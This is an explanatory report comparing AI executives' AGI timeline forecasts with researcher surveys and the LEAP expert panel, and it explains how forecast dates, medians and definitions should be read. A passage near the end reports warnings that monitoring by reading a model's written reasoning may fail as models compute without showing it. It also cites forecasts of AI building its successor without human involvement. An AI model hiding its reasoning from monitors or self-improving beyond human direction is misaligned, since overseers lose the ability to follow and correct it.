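# When AI executives and independent assessors expect transformative AI, and why their dates differ

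## Who is being compared, and what does a forecast date mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, and the people who run AI companies tend to give earlier dates than outside observers. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A few months later, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median date of 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel. LEAP's experts are AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Taken at face value, the two forecasts are twenty years apart.

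Hassabis's figure was already a year old when the moderator at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, read it back to him and asked whether he still held it. He was "still on the same kind of timeline", he answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Fortune (2026) reported this as a 50% chance "within the decade", and NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* gave the year as 2030. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI was two to three years away, down from three to five, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported. By then he had given up the daily running of the laboratory to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The newer estimate doesn't include a probability, so it is harder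 to compare with other people's forecasts, even though it sounds more definite than "50% by 2030".

### The forecasters

Executives of AI companies see the next generation of models before anyone else, and they know their own firms' research and spending plans. But they also founded or joined companies that bet on fast progress, so it would be surprising to find one who expected AGI in 2080. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes them as among the most accurate about recent progress, but also as too optimistic and needing to raise money.

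Published AI researchers know the technology from the literature and from their own projects, which may cover a narrow part of the field. The research group AI Impacts surveys them by writing to authors at leading AI venues, so its samples include only researchers who have published there and who choose to reply. In one such survey, published in 2018, the people who replied had spent less time in the field and had lower citation counts than those who did not, and those traits were associated with more optimistic views on timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes two other weaknesses of expert surveys: framing, where the wording of a question shifts the answer, and anchoring, where a number in the respondent's mind pulls the answer towards it.

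*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at leading AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Most of them have roughly the same information as the public, in more detail, and a minority have inside knowledge of an AI laboratory. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the recruiters' lists joined, as did 96 of the 881 policy professionals. The paper reports that its main conclusions hold when the answers are reweighted so that participants resemble the original target group in observable traits. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as prior enthusiasm for AI. LEAP pays its members partly for accuracy, using a scoring formula under which forecasters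 do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

Superforecasters have an unusually accurate record. The LEAP panel includes 60 of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of the 60 finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They work from public information and earned their title mostly on questions about near-term politics. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

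Open forecasting platforms combine forecasts that anyone can enter. On Metaculus, the best known, nearly 2,000 people have answered the AGI question using public information. These forecasters are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually keen on AI.

Small specialist teams use the same public information but spend far more time on it. One example is Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with very strong records. One of its leaders, Eli Lifland, later worked on the AI 2027 scenario. Because such teams select for both skill and interest in AI, it is hard to tell which produces their earlier dates.

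Officials, or academics commissioned by a government, write government reports. They read the published evidence and consult the other groups, and some government bodies also test models before release. Governments choose them for their standing and subject knowledge, seldom for their forecasting record.

The groups overlap. Laboratory staff sit on LEAP, and people who forecast on Metaculus also join specialist teams, so two groups that agree may include some of the same people.

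### Reading a forecast

A forecast of AGI is a distribution of probability over years, and a single date is one point on it. Take an invented forecaster, Ana, who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2036 and a 90% chance by the end of 2070. Her beliefs look like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2028 | 10% | |
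| 2029–2036 | 40% | 5% |
| 2037–2070 | 40% | about 1.2% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | |

Suppose Ana thinks AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2028 and an even chance of arriving by 2036. If asked whether AGI could come by 2028, she will say yes, but if asked when she expects it, she will say 2036. The first year is an early-tail date, meaning a year by which she thinks AGI is possible but unlikely, and the second is her median. If one newspaper prints the first answer and another prints the second, the two reports will seem to conflict even though her forecast is the same. Executives often talk about when AGI could arrive, while survey headlines usually report medians, so comparing the two can make this difference look like a disagreement about AI.

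The date someone "expects" could be their average or their median. Ana's average is well after her median because her distribution has a long late tail. If we place each block of probability at the middle of its period, and the last 10% at 2085, her average is about 2046. If part of that 10% is "never", she has no average date. Medians avoid this problem, which is one reason forecasters prefer them.

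The spread is the distance between the early and the late dates, and it can matter as much as the median. Ana's spread is 42 years from the 10% point to the 90% point. For the LEAP experts, the middle half of the distribution alone runs from 2039 to 2065. At Davos, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said of his own forecast that it was "very hard for me to see how it could take longer" than a few years. This is a claim about the late dates, and someone can reject it while sharing his early dates.

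LEAP's 2050 is also a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes something else first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happened, and the answers were 2050 at the median, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To turn these into plain forecasts, multiply by 0.8:

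- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The chance then reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if it rises in a straight line between those dates. This calculation is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But Hassabis's 50% forecast had no such condition, so the gap between comparable forecasts is closer to 27 years than 20.

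The wording also asked the experts to forecast what their fellow panelists will say, which is different from forecasting AGI. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates the problem with another LEAP question, on whether AI progress up to 2030 will have been "rapid". Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time and to wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. Then the chance that the panel says "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The respondent should therefore answer 36% to a question about the panel, despite believing that rapid progress is only 23% likely.

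The institute asked about the panel's verdict because it can check that verdict and score forecasts against it, whereas in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question separates a stubborn member's private opinion from what the group will conclude. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted that the flaw did not invalidate the rest of the report. For AGI, asking this way could make the date later or earlier, because a cautious panel might recognise AGI years late and an excitable one might announce it too soon.

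The usual way to combine a group's forecasts is to take the median of the members' medians. This tends to be more accurate than most individual members as long as their errors are independent, but it hides disagreement. If half of a panel were sure of 2030 and half were sure of 2070, the combined median could be 2050, a year no one on the panel believes in. LEAP's team therefore also builds pooled distributions, which include both each member's own uncertainty and the differences between members. Across the questions in LEAP's first three surveys where members could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. An executive's early date might therefore be well within the panel's range but far from its middle.

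A percentage in a group result can be either a probability or a share of the experts. "A 25% chance by 2039" means that the typical expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, not that a quarter of the experts expect it by then. The first LEAP paper contained the figure 23% twice. One was the share of experts whose median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The paper first described the other as the chance of "rapid" progress, but after titotal's criticism this was corrected to the share of panelists expected to choose that description.

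### AGI and transformative AI

Almost every source defines AGI differently. Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). LEAP requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost.

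Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This defines it by its effects, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do, so either could arrive without the other. Firms might be slow to use a system that matches people at everything, and a system with odd gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy.

People who agree on when AI will become highly capable can disagree on how much it will change society. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. LEAP also measures impact separately, on a scale borrowed from the writer Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such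 as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. In spring 2026 experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The same panel's chance of AGI by 2039, after the multiplication above, was about 20%. The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so a few very confident experts could account for part of the difference. Judging by these numbers, many experts think AI could transform society before a panel would agree to call it AGI.

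### Three explanations for the gap

The two sides may mean different events by the same word. If different definitions explain the gap between their dates, the gap should shrink when both sides answer the same precisely worded question. The same respondents should also move their dates by years when a researcher changes the wording, and executives with the least demanding definitions should have the earliest dates.

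Executives may instead give earlier dates because they have used models that outsiders have not, and so have better evidence. If so, technical staff in the same laboratories, who see the same models and give fewer interviews, should also expect early dates. Outsiders should move towards the executives' dates once the models come out, and the executives' short-range predictions should be more accurate than everyone else's.

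Executives may also have reasons to give early dates whatever they believe. Early dates help them raise money and recruit staff. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. If incentives influence executives' forecasts, their predictions should tend to be too early, and their dates should vary with the audience and the company's need for capital. Self-selection would produce early dates even if executives were sincere, because people who expect AGI soon are the ones who start AGI companies. In that case, the same people should have given early dates before they had anything to sell.

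## What dates do AI executives give, and how far do they agree?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything in one to two years, while Demis Hassabis, on the same stage, gave a range of five to ten years. By October Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two or three years. Between those two statements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI was already here for many tasks. All four dates fall well before LEAP's 2050, but they differ from each other by a few months to nearly a decade.

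The claims also differ in form. Very few come with a probability, and the rest are bare dates, company targets or remarks about what might happen.

### The Davos session, January 2026

Minton Beddoes opened the session "The Day After AGI" by reading Amodei his prediction, made in Paris a year earlier, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model able to do everything a human could do, at the level of a Nobel laureate, in many fields. Amodei more or less stood by it, saying that it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen but that he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be "that far off". Later, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he thought we might have AI better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". Counting from January 2026, that means early 2027 to early 2028, or a little later.

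Amodei bases his date on a feedback loop in which a model that writes good code and does useful AI research helps its makers build the next model sooner. The next model is better at both jobs, so the one after it arrives sooner still. As a sign that this had begun, he cited engineers at Anthropic who told him they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He thought a model might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. After that, the pace depends on how much of the loop AI can speed up, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as parts it can't.

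Fortune reported that Amodei told a Davos audience that week that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. His remarks on stage with Hassabis were much less firm. He said "I don't know" and "might" about software engineers, and the jobs forecast he stood by covered only entry-level white-collar work. He put no probability on any of these forecasts.

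Amodei himself noticed that it seemed odd to forecast that AI could beat everyone at everything by about 2028 but that half of entry-level office jobs might last until 2030. He attributed the gap to the labour market's ability to adapt. Most people once worked on farms, then in factories, then in offices, and he expected some of the same adjustment this time before the speed of change overwhelmed it. His date for what AI can do is therefore earlier than his date for its effect on the economy, though people often quote the two as one prediction.

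Hassabis agreed that coding had made remarkable progress, but he doubted how far that progress would extend to other fields. He argued that programming and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because people can verify the output. Checking a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may require an experiment, which takes longer. He also thought AI lacked the ability to come up with the question, theory or hypothesis in the first place, which he considered much harder than solving a problem somebody else has posed. He guessed that "one or two missing ingredients" stood in the way and expected researchers to find them eventually.

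He said it was unknown whether Amodei's loop could fully close. He thought it might in coding and mathematics, but that in messier fields "you may need AGI itself" to close it. If that is right, the loop can't produce AGI in those fields, because it would need AGI before it could start.

Hassabis gave two timelines that day that don't fit together well. He stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, but later in the session he referred to "my timelines of like five to 10 years away", which from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 puts half the probability before that range begins. Tom's Guide reported that he had also told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away. An analyst could defend either 2030 or 2033 as Hassabis's date in early 2026, depending on which statement they use.

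Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) described Amodei's and Hassabis's views on AGI timelines and other matters as "starkly different", but their own account was milder. Amodei said the difference came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding", and acknowledged that Hassabis might be right and he himself wrong. When Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time they next met, both said the main thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis also named world models, which learn how the physical world behaves, and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He said researchers would need to solve these too if self-improvement wasn't enough by itself.

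### What the leaders said later in 2026

Hassabis shortened his estimate during the year. In May he suggested that AGI might arrive around 2030 or possibly sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer" and gave an estimate of two to three years, which Tom's Guide works out as 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer earlier estimates, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. In an April interview with Y Combinator, he had still listed serious gaps: models don't update what they know when they encounter something new, they lose track of details over long tasks, and they make basic mistakes in logic. He thinks AGI requires solving these problems, so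 his October estimate implies that somebody will solve them by 2029.

Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). He said this in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a profile of the company that TIME published on 26 August. He was referring to a generation of models that OpenAI calls Astra, which he expected to be the company's first that could invent new things in a way that mattered. He regards that ability as especially close to what he means by AGI. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 agents split up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts separately and assembled a possible proof.

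Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told TIME that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. This is an estimate of progress, not a probability, and Infobae points out that the scale it uses doesn't exist outside the company. Turning the estimate into a date would also require an assumption about speed, since the last fifth of a project can take longer than everything before it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week later and declared that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's other remarks that year. By January, according to Fortune, he had said that we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards "superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. In July he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News'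 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI systems can improve themselves faster than humans can understand or control. Yet in August Altman still expected AGI in December, which is inconsistent with his January remark if "AGI" meant the same thing both times. His August forecast was about when he would be willing to apply the label, and outsiders can check that only against his own announcement.

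His more recent remarks have been about pace. At an Amazon Web Services conference on 1 December, he said that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He predicted that what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, a very strong claim with no threshold for judging whether it had come true.

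Huang made his claim on Nvidia's earnings call, the day TIME published the Altman profile. According to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, he was asked about the race to AGI and said there was little to argue about, because the industry hasn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. He said that for many tasks, we can say we have achieved AGI. That qualification greatly weakens the claim, because the "general" in AGI is meant to exclude systems that are good at many tasks and poor at others. He also predicted that Nvidia might soon need only about 40,000 human employees, alongside 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones.

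Nvidia had a result to support this optimism. Its agent system, AVO, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. The model inside AVO, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had scored 30.16% without Nvidia's additions. Nvidia left the model unchanged but added a memory that survives when its working context fills up and a supervisor that pushes the agent to try a new strategy when it starts repeating itself. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those is not a perfect score on the benchmark. The increase from 30% may therefore reflect easier games as well as the added memory and supervisor, so it is a poor basis for judging how close AGI is.

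### Dates for automating AI research

Some insiders have given dates for the automation of AI research, which is narrower and easier to define than AGI. Amodei's argument depends on this event.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told TIME that automating an AI researcher's work was one of the company's research goals, according to Infobae. A target differs from a forecast because a company can set an ambitious deadline to help organise the work, even if it thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting it. OpenAI attached no probability to the March 2028 target.

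In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. His median date is therefore in 2028, around late summer if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, or around May if it means by the start. He leaves about a 40% chance that it happens in 2029 or later, or never.

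Clark's milestone is harder to reach than OpenAI's. An automated researcher could do the work of a skilled employee while people still choose the projects, but Clark's system would have to build its successor without people directing it. So someone could consistently expect OpenAI to meet its target and still agree with Clark that there is a 40% chance his milestone won't be reached in time.

| Who | When and where | What | Date | Form of the claim |
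|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | August 2026, earnings call | AGI "for many tasks" | Already | Assertion with a qualifier |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026, TIME | A system he considers AGI | By end of 2026 | Bare date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, Davos | AI better than humans at everything | Early 2027 to early 2028, "maybe a little longer" | Hedged guess, no probability |
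| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI successor built without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Probabilities |
| Demis Hassabis, Alphabet | October 2026, WSJ Magazine | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Range, no probability |
| Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind | January 2026, Davos | The same | 50% by end of 2030; also "five to 10 years" | Probability, and a looser range |

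A single year therefore can't summarize when AI executives expect AGI. The far end of Hassabis's October range is almost three years after Altman's date, and the far end of his January range is about nine years after it. Averaging the dates wouldn't help, because the rows describe different achievements. Two of the rows come from the same company but differ in confidence. Amodei finds it very hard to see how his version could take more than a few years, while Clark gives a sizeable chance that the loop behind it will still need people at the end of 2028. Both can be right, since AI could speed up research a great deal while humans remain involved, but Clark gives a slow outcome more weight than Amodei seems to.

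### What the leaders disagree about

Amodei and Hassabis both accept that AI already writes much of the code at their companies, but they differ on whether success at code will carry over to research. Amodei's loop only needs models to become good enough at AI research to shorten the wait for the next model. A system that proposes mostly ordinary experiments and runs thousands of them might be enough. Hassabis sets a harder test. In October he described an Einstein test, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. (Exame reports a version with a cut-off of 1901 and the discoveries of 1905.) The test fits his main hope for AI, that it will be "the ultimate tool for science" (from his Stanford talk, quoted in McDowell 2026).

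Progress in 2026 hasn't settled this. In December Altman pointed out that at the start of the year few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics, and people were not yet commonly using models to build whole applications. Both are the kind of work that Hassabis had already said would be easier to automate, because somebody can check the answer. AI research falls somewhere in between. A training run produces a score, so a machine can tell a good result from a bad one, but somebody has to decide which of many possible runs to use the chips for. Evidence that AI systems make that choice as well as strong researchers do would support Amodei's view much more strongly than further proofs or software would.

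The two men also disagree about how much the physical world slows things down, though they agree on the facts more than their dates suggest. Amodei himself listed chips and training time as limits. In December, TechRadar reprinted an older line of his, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust". *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the line as a reminder that even superintelligent AI can't bypass physical bottlenecks. The overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

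A hypothetical laboratory needs twelve months to produce each new model, six for research and programming and six for obtaining chips and training. If AI does the research and programming ten times as fast, those six months shrink to about two and a half weeks and the cycle to 6.6 months, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if research and programming took no time, the cycle would be only twice as fast. If research and programming fill nine-tenths of the cycle instead, the same tenfold speedup cuts twelve months to 2.3, which is more than five times as fast. Two people who agree on how good AI is at coding can therefore expect very different futures because they disagree about *p*, the share of the cycle that AI speeds up. Neither man gave a figure for *p* at Davos.

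Hassabis has another reason to consider physical limits. His definition of AGI includes robotics, so for him the loop has to work with hardware, and physical machines can't run experiments as fast as software can. Amodei's "better than humans at everything" sounds just as demanding, but the mechanism he described is about code and research.

The leaders also disagree about whether today's methods are enough. Current products are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis said the only debate in his mind was whether LLMs were "a key component or the only component" of AGI, and that Google DeepMind was pursuing both possibilities by scaling up what exists and looking for new architectures. Around the time of Davos, according to Fortune, he thought that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". Amodei's argument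 depends less on forecasting breakthroughs, because better models could find whatever is missing. But a loop built on current methods might stall when it needs an idea that those methods can't produce. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so an estimate that depends on one or two should have a long tail of later dates, which the October range of 2028 to 2029 doesn't show.

### Doubts inside and near the industry

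Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects even the milder position. He calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. In the CMSWire interview, Hassabis said that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and that he was sure LeCun was wrong. LeCun objects to LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence, so their faster progress on tests doesn't directly answer him. But his objection becomes harder to defend as LLM-based systems become able to do more.

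Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, accepts more of the current approach but still told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. That is close to the far end of the range Hassabis gave at Davos, so a sceptic and an optimist in the industry can be closer on dates than two optimists speaking on different days.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Over the same months, Hassabis saw agents as a reason to bring his date forward. The two may have been judging similar products against different expectations, so it is hard to treat an executive's surprise as evidence without knowing what he expected. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, talked at Davos about how useful AI is rather than when it will arrive. The Hindustan Times reported him as saying that AI has to do something useful that changes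 outcomes for people and industries if it is to attract investment.

### Dates that depend on choices

The executives are forecasting something they partly control. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even he predicted might be good, so society could get the transition right, and Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. He thought that if governments stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and they could work that out.

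On 30 November Altman wrote that the constraints on progress in the immediate term would be alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people intend, and monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what it is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past successive capability thresholds. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported Brockman's explanation that current monitoring methods, which rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out, may work less well as models do more of their computation without showing it. If the industry adopted the proposed thresholds, a laboratory with the chips and ideas for a stronger model might still have to wait.

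This makes the executives' dates conditional forecasts, like LEAP's, although the executives seldom state the condition. Amodei's forecast of one to two years assumes that no agreement slows the laboratories down. OpenAI's date of March 2028 assumes that its safety work keeps up with its models. In September 2026 the company had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

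## What do researcher surveys, expert panels and forecasters say?

Executives' dates for AGI range from "already" to the mid-2030s, and dates from outside the companies vary more widely. The largest recurring survey of AI researchers gives 2042 for machines that beat people at every task, and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation. But a few forecasters with no AI product to sell expect AI to be driving its own development by 2027 or 2028, about as early as any date Amodei gave at Davos. How reliable these dates are depends on whom the organisers asked, how they worded the question, and how they combined the answers into one year.

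### The survey of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI research venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

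The combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the two dates are so far apart, though definitions and wording may explain part of the gap.

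Both dates come from averaging researchers' forecasts, rather than from a typical researcher's answer. Some respondents are given years and asked for probabilities, while others are given probabilities and asked for years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2042, even though the middle researcher thinks HLMI by then is less likely than not.

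Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls, and he argues against reducing the result to one median year. He pooled the task and occupation questions from the 2023 round and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range is closer to what the researchers told AI Impacts than a single year such as 2042. The early end matters too, since the HLMI forecast in the same round already had a 10% chance by 2027, twenty years before its 50% date.

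The most common complaint about ESPAI is that most of the researchers invited don't reply. When Grace (2024) summarised the previous round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the invitation, and would have answered differently from those who replied. The response rate has since fallen to 10%.

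Grace answered objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, using data from the 2023 round:

- Surveys that go to more than 20,000 people tend to get response rates of around 10%, according to a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that she cites. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.
- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part so that the uninterested would reply too.
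- Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.
- When AI Impacts kept only the people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of human extinction or something similar stayed at 5%.

This defends the survey's risk figures, which most critics had attacked, better than it defends the dates. A 10% response rate can be normal for a survey this size and still leave out people who think differently. The invitation was vague but didn't hide that the survey was about the future of AI, and people who expect a lot of AI progress may be keener than others to answer questions about that. Grace reports that people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied only 84% as often as the average invitee, and that those who replied expected HLMI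 earlier than other respondents. This particular bias therefore makes the survey's date too late. Low response rates also affect comparisons between questions less than the dates themselves, because the same sort of people answered every question.

The researchers' answers also appear inconsistent. In the 2023 round, according to 80,000 Hours, they gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. Part of the mismatch may arise because the first figure comes from averaged curves and the second is a median of individual answers. AI Impacts also gave most questions to a random fraction of the respondents, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves. But random groups should hold similar views, which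 makes it hard to attribute the whole mismatch to chance. 80,000 Hours suggests that the respondents may not have thought about the questions very carefully.

AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. How much this matters depends on what the survey is for. If company staff should make up 5% of the sample, none of them replied, and all of them would have given HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, adding them would raise the combined chance only from 50% to 52%. That would hardly move the date for AI researchers as a whole. But if the aim is to learn what the people closest to the newest models think, the survey would have left out the most relevant respondents.

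The age of the answers probably matters more. They were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the 2042 date can't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates but argues that they are still worth having, because policymakers act on some guess about the future whether or not they write it down.

### The standing panel

Unlike ESPAI, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey questions the same panel every month, so changes in its forecasts are less likely to come from changes in who replied. The AGI question comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

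In that wave, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank as a "technology of the century" and superforecasters 34%, and the chances for a "technology of the millennium" were 24% and 23%. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because both groups rely mostly on the same public information.

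Individual members' forecasts also differ widely, even where the groups' medians agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example from an earlier wave, on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%.

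The institute also asked about the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps this measure. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. When the survey opened, the best model's horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the experts' date implies about three years per doubling, even though a single model had just doubled the record. Many panelists had probably answered before METR's update, but the experts' 2030 date still looks late. Their AGI date may be late for the same reason, though METR's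 tasks are much narrower than the work of every non-physical occupation.

The sharpest dispute about LEAP concerns a question on AI in 2030. In the survey's first wave, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of that year, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized the question.

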